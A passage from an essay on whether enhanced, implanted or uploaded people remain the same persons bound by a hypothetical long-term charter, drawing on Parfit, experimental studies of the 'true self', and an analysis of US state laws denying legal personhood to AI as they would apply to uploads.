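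Schneider raises the more basic worry that the original person may not survive to enjoy the improvement. She points out that a thing can survive some changes and not others. An espresso machine is still the same machine after someone switches it off, but not after it melts. If an enhancement removes one of Nadia's essential properties, the sharper mind belongs to somebody else. Schneider thinks transhumanists usually assume that a person is essentially a pattern of memories and mental organisation. On that view, erasing someone's whole childhood would remove something essential, while routine repair of ageing cells would not. The cases in between are unclear. She asks whether a student would survive gaining a working-memory chip to help her through law school, or a new sense such as echolocation. Greatly increasing someone's intelligence would probably involve many changes of this kind.

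Schneider also suggests a reply for transhumanists. People ordinarily survive from one moment to the next, so they should also survive enhancements that imitate the way brains naturally change. This argument would support survival through gradual enhancements better than through sudden ones. Schneider doubts that it covers the radical changes transhumanists want.

Adding to a mind is different from deleting part of it. In the earlier example, a woman has 10,000 direct psychological links to herself the day before. Suppose a chip gives her the capacity for 50,000 more memories and skills but leaves the old ones alone. She still has all 10,000 links, but they now make up only a sixth of her mind. Parfit's threshold depends on how many links remain, so the addition does not affect whether she meets it. Someone who cares about the proportion will say that the woman who signed has become a small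 part of someone larger. Parfit's measure seems better for deciding who holds a promise, because under a proportional measure people who learned a great deal would gradually lose their claims.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) argues that transhumanists rely on two incompatible views of the self. They want to become posthumans because they care about their own future existence. Parfit held that such concern makes sense only on the Simple View, which treats identity as a deep further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. But to show that people can become posthumans, transhumanists usually say that identity is just a continuing pattern, which is a form of the Complex View.

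One response is to accept the pattern view and insist that survival still matters. Weir considers the philosopher Ernest Sosa's analogy, in which someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces should start valuing such solids. Likewise, we should value whatever survival turns out to be. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably care about it less when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

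The philosopher Mark Johnston has a better reply for Nadia's purposes. He accepts that identity may not be what matters in bizarre cases, such as one person dividing into two, but denies that we can infer anything from this about normal ones. Weir objects that transhumanists are interested in precisely the bizarre cases. His objection is fair for uploads, but nobody has copied Nadia. Weir aims his argument at people who replace their whole nervous system, and leaves open how far it applies to more moderate changes.

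This dilemma still applies to merged people. Weir imagines a "hemisphere upgrade", in which silicon circuits replace half of someone's brain. Suppose Nadia had one and the other signatories asked whether she could still release them. On the pattern view, the answer would depend on a line drawn for convenience, while on the Simple View it would depend on a fact that no court could establish. Courts would probably presume that she is the same person if she has the same body and legal name. This is sensible because both are easy to check and neither changes when she upgrades her implant.

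### Which changes people see as ending a self

A court or an electorate would also have its own intuitions about which changes make someone a different person. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) found that most people care more about moral character than about memory, which philosophers have usually stressed.

In their first experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each participant read one of five outcomes and rated the statement that the patient is "still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing else had changed, 2.7 when Jim could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. On average, participants disagreed that he was still Jim only when he had lost his moral conscience, which had an average rating of 4.8.

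Another 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Removing moral traits scored 61% on average, compared with 52% for personality, 40% for desires and 39% for memories. Some pills were cures, and one that removed psychopathy scored 74%.

Another of the experiments is closer to Nadia's case. Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting an old friend after 40 years and to rate how far various changes had altered his true self. Moral changes averaged 62%. Becoming better at planning ahead scored 39%, knowing more words 34%, and becoming better at multitasking 32%. The results tentatively suggest that people would more readily accept Nadia as the signatory if she had become cleverer than if she had become cruel, though a radical enhancement would bring much larger gains than these. FORRT's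 *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one attempted replication of the 2014 work, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful.

The direction of a change also affects whether people judge someone to be the same person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) took his example from the railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories, in which Phineas changes by the same amount, either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants then chose between one character who thinks Phineas is the same person after the accident and another who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists. They were more inclined to call him a different person when he had become worse.

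Tobia then repeated the experiment with another 140 people, using Parfit's Russian nobleman. In the reversed version, the young man wants to keep his land and the older man wants to give it to the peasants. Participants were more willing to let the older man release his wife from her promise when he had become generous than when he had become selfish. They had to choose between one character, who said the husband was the same man and could release her, and another, who said he was a different man and could not. This was a weakness, because nobody could answer that he was the same man but that she should keep her word anyway.

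Tobia's later paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, tested another kind of standing. In its scenario, John has given personal data to a research project that will destroy a volunteer's data only at that volunteer's request. After brain surgery reverses his character, the patient asks the project to destroy John's data. Participants were again more willing to grant the request if the patient's character had improved.

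| Case | Average after a change for the better | Average after a change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Phineas after the accident (Tobia) | 2.61 | 3.26 |
| The Russian who wants to release his wife (Tobia) | 2.85 | 3.63 |
| The patient who wants John's data destroyed (Tobia) | 2.77 | 3.80 |

On this scale, 1 means the same person and 7 means a different person. Every average is below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards calling him the same person even after a change for the worse, though decline made them less sure.

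### Whether they mean it literally

When people say a friend is "not the same person" after a semester abroad, they don't mean that she has died. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, suspected that participants had understood the experiments in this looser sense. They repeated Tobia's Phineas study with 301 people and got almost the same result, with averages of 2.65 after improvement and 3.32 after decline. They also asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and the two characters who disagree. After they dropped 33 participants whose answers made no sense, 93% counted one person when Phineas improved and 92% when he declined, so hardly anyone thought that one man had died and another had taken his place.

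Debts are another good test, since a new person would not owe the old one's money. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, told 289 Americans about a kind woman who borrows $10,000, gets a speeding ticket on the way home and then needs part of her brain replaced. In one version she forgets how to swim, and in the other she loses her moral conscience. Participants thought losing her conscience changed her much more. Yet 87% said she still had to repay the loan and 92% said she had to pay the fine, with no detectable difference between the two versions. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check but were kept in the sample, which makes the result a little less secure.

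Protzko and colleagues then imagined surgeons swapping the brains of two women, one of whom owed $2,000. Of the 257 participants who thought that somebody still had to pay, half took all the money from the account of the debtor's original body, and only 21% took it all from the account of her mind. Lawyers, accountants and bank managers were more inclined than other people to charge the body's account. On this evidence, almost nobody would let Nadia out of her duties under the charter because she said an implant had made her someone new. She has kept her body and most of her mind, and she still draws her share of the reserve.

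### Why this helps enhanced claimants

Whether a signatory is still bound by an old duty is a separate question from whether they can release someone else from one. Tobia's experiments suggest that people's approval of how a signatory has changed affects the second. Suppose treatments make Nadia sharper and more patient, while over the same years a stroke leaves Owen, another signatory, slow and suspicious. Both have changed equally. Nadia asks for release from the charter and Owen wants to keep it. Other people will tend to see Nadia as the same woman at her best and say that Owen is no longer himself. They may then give her opinion more weight, although he is as closely connected to his earlier self as she is to hers.

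Calling people "enhanced" implies that the change is an improvement before anyone has examined it. Enhanced people may also do much of the judging, and they are likely to approve of a change they chose for themselves.

The bias can turn against Nadia if people dislike her new opinions. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* lists a 2025 replication by Lee and Feldman, which confirmed that people think someone else's change for the better brings that person closer to their true self, though the effect was about half as large as in the original study. According to Peer Community In, which organises reviews of research, participants also saw a change as closer to the true self when it agreed with their own moral and political views, whether they were liberal or conservative. In a dispute over the charter, people who want to end it would probably see the changed Nadia as the real one, while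 people who want to keep it would see her as someone else, and both sides could be sincere.

This advantage has limits. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes research finding that moral change, for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did, so a treatment that made Nadia saintly might also make people doubt that she was the same person. It may help that she chose the treatments. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work, Jennifer Rowe asked whether people would be more likely to accept the changed Gage as the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. Korsgaard would presumably say that they should accept him if he did.

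Tobia mentions a useful check, adapted from a test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed to expose status quo bias. The check is to imagine an equal change in the opposite direction before deciding whether a change has ended someone's standing. If a court would let Nadia release the others after a large gain in ability but would refuse Owen after an equal loss, it needs a reason other than a preference for gains, such as that the loss left Owen unable to understand the question.

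### Two patients with devices in their brains

Doctors have already had to decide which state a patient should be in when he chooses his own treatment. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) reports the case of a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in his brain. The electrical stimulation helped him move but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically and ran up large debts, and his doctors judged him incompetent to make decisions. When they adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement recovered, but he could not get out of bed. He could live either in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. His doctors asked him to decide while the stimulation was off. He chose to have it on and went to the psychiatric hospital.

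The doctors switched the device off because they wanted a competent decision and the man was competent only without stimulation, not because they wanted to consult an earlier self. The same reasoning would favor leaving Nadia's implant on, because she reasons better with it. If the other signatories demanded that she switch it off before voting on the charter, they would be asking for a less capable Nadia because she was closer to the original. Switching it off also would not turn her back into the woman she was in 2026, since she would still have decades of later memories and would be missing abilities she had come to rely on.

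Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, lost a device she had come to rely on in a similar way. She had lived with severe epilepsy since early childhood, and she joined a trial of an implant that monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication or get somewhere safe. The implant did none of her thinking, so she was not a merged person in the strict sense, but she felt that she and the device had become one. NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money, and the trial participants had to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep her implant, but were unsuccessful. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook (2023) discuss her case in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* and ask whether removing such a device against a patient's will could violate her human rights.

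If Leggett was right about herself, taking the implant out removed part of the person she had become rather than uncovering the real patient underneath. The same might be true of Nadia, so the other signatories could not treat Nadia without the implant as a neutral judge. If a company owns the implant and can withdraw it or change its software, the company also has some control over which version of Nadia votes.

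### Asking a saved copy

A mind that runs on a computer offers a more direct way to consult an earlier self. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists several safeguards against harmful changes to minds. One is to let earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later modifications after seeing their effects. A danger discussed in the paper is a change of motive that prevents its own reversal. For example, someone might make herself fiercely loyal to a cause without foreseeing the consequences, and then not want to undo the change. Employers, churches or governments might also press people into such changes.

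They give the idea only a line. For an uploaded person, it might work like this:

1. Before the change, technicians save a complete copy of her mind and leave it switched off.
2. They make the change in the running mind only.
3. She lives with it for a trial period, say a year.
4. The technicians start the copy and show it how the year went.
5. The copy approves the change or vetoes it, and after a veto the technicians undo it.

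The copy is an attractive reviewer because it has the old motives and the new evidence. Ulysses had to guess how the song would affect him when he gave his orders. The copy is like a second Ulysses who has had wax in his ears and can see what the song did to the first.

The first problem is who gets to start the copy. If the changed woman controls it, she can leave it off, and she is most likely to do so in the very cases the safeguard is meant for. So someone else, perhaps a court or a clinic, has to hold it, which gives the holder great power over her. A dishonest holder could start the copy a hundred times, brief it differently each time and report only the preferred answer. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that exact copies would let people experiment on a mind to find its weaknesses and then exploit them.

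Somebody also has to tell the copy what has happened. This is manageable after a year, but a copy that slept from 2130 to 2180 would wake knowing nothing about the world in which it had to decide. The changed woman would be the best witness, but she has a stake in the answer and may be far too persuasive for the copy to cope with. If she told it very little, it might veto the change out of ignorance, but if it spent years catching up, it would change too and no longer be the earlier state that everybody wanted to consult. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "guardian AIs" to protect humans from very persuasive systems. One of these could brief the copy instead, but someone would have to choose the guardian.

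Whether the copy is itself a party is harder to settle than either of these. Suppose an uploaded signatory saves a copy of herself soon after the signing and runs it decades later for a review. By Parfit's measure of connectedness, the copy has the better claim to be the woman who signed, because it has hardly changed since. But the other woman has lived under the charter and kept her side of it for all those decades. On the psychological view that rules out competitors, neither would be the signatory while both were running, so the review would have no signatory to consult. Weir describes the philosopher David Lewis's alternative, in which two people shared one body and mind before the split. Both would then have signed, and the charter would have more than the 8 billion parties it appeared to have.

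It seems more sensible to treat the copy as an expert witness to what the signatory wanted, without a vote. The copy's veto would then bind the changed woman only if she had agreed to this in advance. That agreement would be another precommitment, and she could challenge it on the same grounds as the charter.

The interval between reviews also matters. Undoing a change after one year would erase a year of the changed woman's life, but undoing it after fifty would be close to killing her, which is a strong argument for frequent reviews. However, at the earlier rate of 80% kept per decade, she loses only about 2% of her links a year. If each year's copy had to judge only the latest year's change, it would probably find nothing to object to. After a century of approvals, only 11% of her original links would be left, a result that a copy from the first year might have vetoed.

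Nadia has no saved copy, so none of this is available to her. Even if someone scanned her in 2080, the copy would remember the signing but would already have the enhanced mind that the others wanted to check. On the median forecast, the first human upload is about a century away, so probably nobody who signed in 2026 would ever have a copy from that year. The safeguard would work best for digital minds, whom the charter excludes, and hardly at all for the people it is meant to protect. A living signatory could leave a letter or a recording explaining why she signed, though neither could respond to later events as a copy could. She could also appoint a friend to speak for her, as the young Russian relied on his wife.

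Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, and prefer to leave room for careful reflection. They do not propose saved copies as a way to make old decisions permanent. A century-long ban on amendments is hard to reconcile with their advice.

### An enhanced majority and an unenhanced minority

If enhancement becomes common, many other signatories will be in Nadia's position. Suppose medicine keeps all 8 billion signatories alive until 2080, and 6 billion of them have enhanced themselves by then. Most of the enhanced want to end the charter. The 2 billion unenhanced signatories want to keep it because they fear they could not hold on to any resources in open competition with cleverer people.

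If the charter is a set of promises that each signatory made to every other, the enhanced cannot end it by themselves. The 6 billion enhanced can give up their own claims, but every signatory will still owe a duty to the 2 billion who refuse. Even a single refusal would keep part of the charter in force. If the charter is more like a constitution, a large enough majority can end it once the bar on amendment has lifted. The enhanced have 75% of the votes, so even a two-thirds rule would not protect the minority. The drafters could have required a separate majority among the unenhanced, but they would have needed to define "enhanced", and people could have switched groups to swing the vote.

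The minority's best argument is that they relied on the agreement, and it holds whether or not the enhanced are still the people who signed. Some of the minority may have turned down enhancement because they trusted the reserve to support them, and it may now be too late or too expensive for them to be enhanced. People who encourage others to rely on an arrangement usually owe them something when they abandon it. The enhanced have also kept drawing their own shares, so they can hardly say that the agreement belonged to other people.

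The enhanced could instead question the minority's competence. Schneider describes a future envisioned by transhumanists in which the enhanced support other people's right to stay as they are, but see these "Naturals" as intellectually disabled. Daniel Wikler (2009) examined the legal side in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. Societies let most adults run their own affairs, even unwisely, and restrict those whose abilities fall below some threshold. That threshold depends partly on how difficult a society makes its ordinary business. If an enhanced majority designed contracts, banking and elections for minds like their own, a person of what is now normal intelligence might no longer be able to manage alone. The enhanced could then justify making decisions for her with the same reasons we now use for some people with cognitive disabilities.

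Allen Buchanan (2009), in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, rejects the idea that enhanced people would matter more than others. He thinks moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons is fully a person, and being much better at it does not make someone more of a person. But he accepts that people of equal status may not always have the same rights. If social cooperation became so demanding that unenhanced people could not take part safely, enhanced people might have a real case for limiting what the unenhanced could decide.

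Under the charter, that case would suit the people who wanted release. A court run by the enhanced could find the 2 billion incompetent and appoint guardians, who would then consent to release on their behalf. The people who wanted release would in effect have granted it to themselves, even though every step might follow ordinary legal practice.

The minority can rightly reply that refusing release takes very little skill. Anna can decline to forgive a loan without knowing how banks work, as long as she knows what the borrower promised and that she still wants it. The unenhanced people of 2080 are also about as capable as everyone was in 2026. If they are not competent to keep the charter, the signatories were not competent to make it, nor was anyone who made a contract, will or property transfer at that time. The enhanced could accept this and declare the charter void from the start, but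 for many of them that would cast doubt on their own property titles.

The remaining option is bargaining, in which the enhanced offer the minority something they would rather have than the charter, such as a guaranteed income or a say over any rule that affects them. An unenhanced person may find it hard to judge an offer from someone much cleverer, so she would need advisers the other side did not choose. She can also refuse, and the enhanced then have to improve the offer until she accepts.

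## Laws that deny personhood to AI, read against an uploaded person

Everyone in that bargain is a legal person, able to sign an agreement and sue if the other side breaks it, but an upload might not be one. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, and the category already includes companies and cities. Since 2022 several US states have passed laws to keep AI out of this category. The drafters of these laws had to define the line between humans and machines, as the drafters of the sample charter did, and none of the state laws mentions uploads.

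### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Idaho passed the first such law, which took effect in July 2022 and provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* defines none of these terms. The first draft had "animals" instead of "nonhuman animals". According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, returned to the committee within a week with a new text, apparently because humans are animals too. She also added a sentence to protect corporations and other organisations that Idaho already recognised.

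North Dakota's legislators started with a similar ban in 2023 but replaced it with a definition. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *H. B. No. 1361*, a "person" is an individual, an organisation or a government body, and the term "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The state code's *Other general definitions* defines an "individual" as a human being. Liebman points out that this law governs how courts read the word "person" in other statutes but does not forbid anyone from granting personhood.

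Utah's 2024 law is stricter. Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories, including plants, land and weather. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) applies this ban to the courts and the legislature, and defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which seeks legal rights for animals, sued, arguing that legislators were dictating legal conclusions to judges. A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it could not properly hear the dispute, so no court has ruled on that argument.

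Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law under which a "person" does not include AI, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware "or any type of machine", according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The bill originally also defined a natural person as a living member of our species, but LegiList's *SB 837* (2025) records that the state Senate replaced that text on 6 April.

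Ohio has only a bill, which state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning and problem solving, and that produces its outputs by algorithms, rules or "other computational methods". The bill declares all such systems nonsentient and bars them from any form of personhood. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, objected that the definition would cover spellcheckers and GPS navigation. Claggett promised to tighten it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page for 2026 still listed the bill as in committee. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session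 ends on 31 December 2026.

Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 would also have denied personhood to AI. The state's House passed it by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, notes Tony Rost, director of The Harder Problem, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. It then stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), though its sponsor, Cody Maynard, may write a new version. A Missouri bill that borrowed the core of Ohio's definition had not passed by mid-year. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported that Adrielle Camuel had announced a Kentucky bill in September under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. Camuel is a Democrat, whereas the sponsors in Idaho, Utah, Ohio and Oklahoma are Republicans, so members of both parties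 have now proposed such laws.

### Four people the drafters did not have in mind

Helen has Alzheimer's disease, and an implant that uses AI restores some of her memory. Leo has gone through most of the gradual procedure, so 90% of his neurons are artificial, but he still has a living human body. Ruth died at 90, and decades later technicians ran an upload from her preserved brain. They then started a second copy from the same scan.

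No court has had to apply these laws to an uploaded person. The entries below are the author's reading of the laws' wording and leave out Oklahoma's failed bill.

| Text | Helen (implant) | Leo (mostly artificial neurons) | Ruth's upload | The second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Person | Person, since nobody has to grant him anything | Probably not a person, but "artificial intelligence" has no definition | Same as the first upload |
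| North Dakota | Person | Person | Text silent: "human being" and "artificial intelligence" could both fit | Text silent, also on whether two copies are one person |
| Utah | Person | Probably a person, as a living member of Homo sapiens | Probably not a person | Probably not a person |
| Tennessee | Person | Probably a person, but the text is silent on people who are partly machine | Not a person, because she runs as a software program | Not a person |
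| Ohio (bill) | Probably a person, though her implant is AI | Text silent: his brain fits the definition of AI, and "natural person" has no definition | Not a person | Not a person |

Helen's case looks easy because a court can treat the implant as AI and the patient as a person. But Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether a patient with an AI-driven implant would be partly AI, and so unable to marry under Ohio's bill. The bill's use of the word "system" gives that reading some support, though a judge would probably find it absurd. The property clause is a more realistic threat to Helen. It attributes any assets "associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for the system's development, deployment or operation. If Helen writes a memoir with the help of her implant, it might be attributed to the manufacturer, the hospital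 or Helen herself.

How these laws would affect Leo depends largely on whether they say "grant" or "recognise". Idaho forbids anyone to grant personhood to AI, but Leo has been a person since birth and doesn't need a grant. Utah also forbids its courts to recognise personhood in AI, so he couldn't rely on his past personhood there if a judge decided that he had become AI. His living body makes that unlikely. Ohio's bill is the most dangerous for him. It defines a person as a natural person or a recognised entity, then excludes AI systems without saying how much of someone's brain a machine may replace before the exclusion applies.

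Unlike Leo, Ruth faces the problem that a human being's legal personhood ends at death. Her upload has to ask for it again, and Idaho and Utah forbid officials to grant it if she is AI. She could argue that her intelligence is not artificial, because it developed in a human brain over 90 years and the technicians only copied it. That is a fair reading of an undefined term, but both states also exclude inanimate objects, and a judge who considers her just a computer may rule against her on that ground alone. Utah's definition of a human being is unlikely to help her, since biologists don't assign programs to species as they do organisms.

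Ruth has her best chance in North Dakota, because of a drafting flaw. The state's definition of a person includes human beings but excludes "an animal", without the word "nonhuman". Since humans are animals, everyone reads the exclusion as covering only other animals. Ruth could ask the court to read "artificial intelligence" the same way, to mean only digital minds that are not human beings. She would still have to prove that she is a human being, which depends on whether the upload is Ruth, or at least the same kind of being.

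Under the Ohio bill, an uploaded person might argue that she actually thinks rather than simulating thought. The distinction between simulation and emulation gives this argument some support, but probably not enough to exempt her. The bill's examples are learning and problem solving, and its reference to "other computational methods" easily covers an emulation.

None of the texts deals with copying. If a North Dakota court accepted the first upload as a person, the definition would not settle whether a second upload is the same person, with a claim to half of Ruth's house, or a new person with no claim to it.

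### Ruth's upload under the Ohio bill

Suppose Ohio had passed the bill unamended and Ruth's upload woke up in Columbus. Before she died, she set aside $200,000 for her running costs. As an AI system, she could not own that money. Because the money is associated with her, the bill would attribute it to whoever is responsible for operating her, probably the clinic. If she found work as a translator, her wages would go to the clinic too.

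She can't remarry her widower, because the bill makes any marriage to an AI system void. Leo would be worse off if a court classed him as AI, because his marriage never ended. Under the bill, no AI system "shall be recognized as a spouse", so he would lose his legal marriage without a divorce, and nobody could identify the month when he lost it. AI systems also may not serve as officers, directors or managers of a company. If Leo had chaired the family firm throughout his treatment, a hostile shareholder could challenge every decision he made after some unknown point.

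The owner of an AI system, or the user who directed it, is responsible for any harm it causes. The owner must also keep proper oversight and control of any system that could affect human welfare, property or public safety. These rules are sensible for a program that trades shares or reads X-rays, but applied to Ruth, they give the clinic a legal reason never to let her go. Even a director who thought she should be free would risk a negligence claim over any harm she caused after her release.

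Ruth herself could not be held liable for anything, because the bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. Suppose a fraudster has himself destructively uploaded the week before his trial. His upload remembers the fraud and knows where the money is, but no Ohio court could convict him. Claggett wants to stop people from using machines to escape liability, but his bill would let this man escape it by being uploaded.

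The bill at least takes away rights and duties together, so it seems to satisfy the rule of "both or neither". But the clinic keeps what the upload earns, which makes her position closer to a slave's than to a stranger's. In *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026), the ethicist David Gunkel describes legal scholars who want to revive Roman slave law as a model for AI, because it dealt with persons who were also things. Gunkel is uncomfortable with the idea. The idea is much worse for uploads, since the Romans also enslaved people who had been born free.

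### Whether responsibility must rest on a human

Most of the sponsors give accountability as a reason. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard said he wanted to act early so that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". If AI systems could be legal persons, a company could give its riskiest work to one that has no money and leave anyone it injured to sue the system.

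This is a good argument about products, because a company chooses what to build and how to train it, and takes the profit. Lawrence Solum, a legal scholar who wrote about AI personhood three decades ago, told Kaste that the law could still recognise AI systems as "limited-purpose legal persons" that can sue, be sued and own shares. Legislators could require such an entity to hold enough money or insurance to pay its victims. Solum would not hold today's AI models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities we associate with a moral being.

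The argument mostly fails for someone who was human. The clinic scanned Ruth but did not design her character. If she commits fraud for her own reasons, she is the obvious person to blame. If the upload preserved her mind, she also has the capacities that Solum finds missing in AI models. Maynard has said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, but Ruth, unlike a hammer, used to be a human neighbour to whom people made promises.

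The sponsors' argument becomes strong again if someone tampers with Ruth. Suppose the clinic edits her to be more obedient, and she then cheats customers for its benefit. The clinic should pay for that, as a manufacturer pays for a defective product. A legislature could make anyone who alters a digital mind liable for the resulting harm, without deciding whether that mind is a person.

### Whether human nature is distinct

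Claggett also cites "imago dei", the belief that God made humans in his own image, which he thinks separates people from synthetic intelligence, however well developed. He says a donkey that could speak would still not be a human. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, told legislators that "a person is a human entity", and a supporter warned that counting lakes and zoo animals as persons would change what humanity is.

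The donkey is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an AI system deserves rights because it talks well, but Ruth bases her claim on having been born human and, she maintains, never having stopped being human. Someone who shares Claggett's faith would still have to decide whether the image of God stays with the body or goes wherever the person goes. If it stays with the body, Leo still has it and Ruth's upload doesn't, yet Claggett's bill puts Leo's status in doubt as well.

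Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make a secular case against personhood for frontier AI. They argue that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground personhood, and that current neural networks are unlikely to have one because of their architecture. Even if these systems were conscious, Hoel and Aguirre think it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of frontier systems makes this worse. An upload reproduces the workings of a human brain, so the argument from architecture is weaker against her, though some theories of consciousness would still exclude her. The point about swarms doesn't count against a single upload, but it would if she ran a thousand copies of herself. Unlike any state's list of excluded things, this kind of argument can explain why the number of copies should matter.

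### Reopening the question

Rost objects that these laws close the question of AI personhood permanently, because none has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. He proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that legislators have to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

"Permanently" is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal any of these statutes by an ordinary majority, including Utah's ban on action by its own legislature. That makes them much weaker precommitments than the sample charter, which nobody may amend for a century. But Rost is right that nothing in them requires legislators to review them. AI companies can hire lobbyists to ask for a change, but an upload would have no vote and could not sue in her own name. Idaho's legislators corrected the word "animals"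 within a week, when the mistake affected the legislators themselves. They would have much less reason to hurry over a mistake that affected only uploads.

If the first human upload happens in 2125, the median forecast, a ten-year sunset adopted now would give legislators about nine chances to reconsider before then. The trigger, a scientific finding about AI cognition, would suit uploads less well because it would not settle whether an upload keeps Ruth's legal status. A technical milestone would be more useful for uploads. The first emulation of a mouse brain would be a good choice, since the neuroscientists in the survey expected it about sixty years before a human one.

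The history of these laws also gives courts little guidance on uploads, because the arguments behind them were mostly about animals and rivers. According to Liebman, Nichols said the farming industry raised the issue with her because it feared personhood for animals. Brooks complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. Rost found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list word for word. The Washington bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights.

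The objection that the laws legislate metaphysics applies mainly to Ohio's bill. Alexander and Simon agree that nobody should be able to marry a chatbot, and they think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious. But they object to a legislature ruling that no machine can ever have feelings. The law already stops people from marrying animals without denying that animals have feelings. Alexander and Simon contrast the bill with the model rules for declaring a patient brain dead, which rely on scientific indicators and which experts frequently update.

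Courts need a clear rule on personhood, and a legislature can grant or withhold it without waiting for philosophers to agree. But the bill's rules on property, marriage, company office and liability would work just as well without the declaration that AI is nonsentient. That declaration could harm Ruth more than the loss of personhood would. A state can punish cruelty to dogs without treating them as persons, and it could protect uploads from pain in the same way. But if the law treats uploads as nonsentient "for all purposes", a prosecutor could not argue that anyone had hurt them.

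### Fictional personhood and legal identity

In 2025 Alexander and Simon, with Frédéric Pinard, compared three ways the law could treat future AI. It could keep treating AI systems as objects. It could give some of them fictional legal personhood, as it does companies, with rights the state may limit or withdraw. Or it could give some of them the kind of legal identity each human has, with rights the state may not take away, such as due process and freedom from slavery. They tentatively preferred legal identity for at least some advanced systems, if these were distinct individuals, but thought that treating the systems of 2025 as objects was adequate.

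Fictional personhood would let Ruth own her $200,000, sign a contract with the clinic and answer for her own debts. But a state can dissolve a company for missing its filings, and creditors can have a bankrupt one wound up. Nobody should be able to do that to Ruth if she is conscious. Fictional personhood might work while a court decides who she is, because it would keep the clinic from getting her money without prejudging the court's decision.

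Legal identity fits her better, but the proposal was written for AI systems that have never had one. Ruth had one for 90 years, with a birth certificate and eventually a death certificate. A court could reopen it, giving her back her name and perhaps her property, along with any unpaid debts. Or it could issue a new identity dated from the day the upload first ran, giving her full rights but no claim on Ruth's estate. The second copy would need a new identity in either case, since two individuals who can disagree and sign different contracts can't sensibly share one. It is less clear that the state should have to issue another each time someone makes a copy.

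Safety is the main objection to giving digital minds rights the state can't withdraw, because humans may need to shut down a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law would allow an off-switch even for an AI system recognised as a natural person, if the suspension is reversible and someone reviews the case. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Even in a reversible suspension, Ruth would lose time with people who go on ageing, so she would have a strong claim to a hearing first. With that protection, the state could recognise her legal identity and still protect the public from her.

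States could also protect people like Helen and Leo with a much smaller change. Nichols added a sentence to Idaho's law so that it does not revoke the status of organisations the state already recognised. A similar sentence could provide that the law does not revoke the status of any individual who has held it as a human being. Leo would then remain a person however many neurons he replaced. Ruth would need a further provision that her status resumes if someone revives her from a preserved brain, and the second copy would need a separate rule. The drafters of the sample charter could add the same sentence to the clause that excludes digital minds, so that a signatory who replaced her neurons one at a time would keep her share and her vote.

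## Resources and votes reserved for humans: Shulman and Bostrom's proposal

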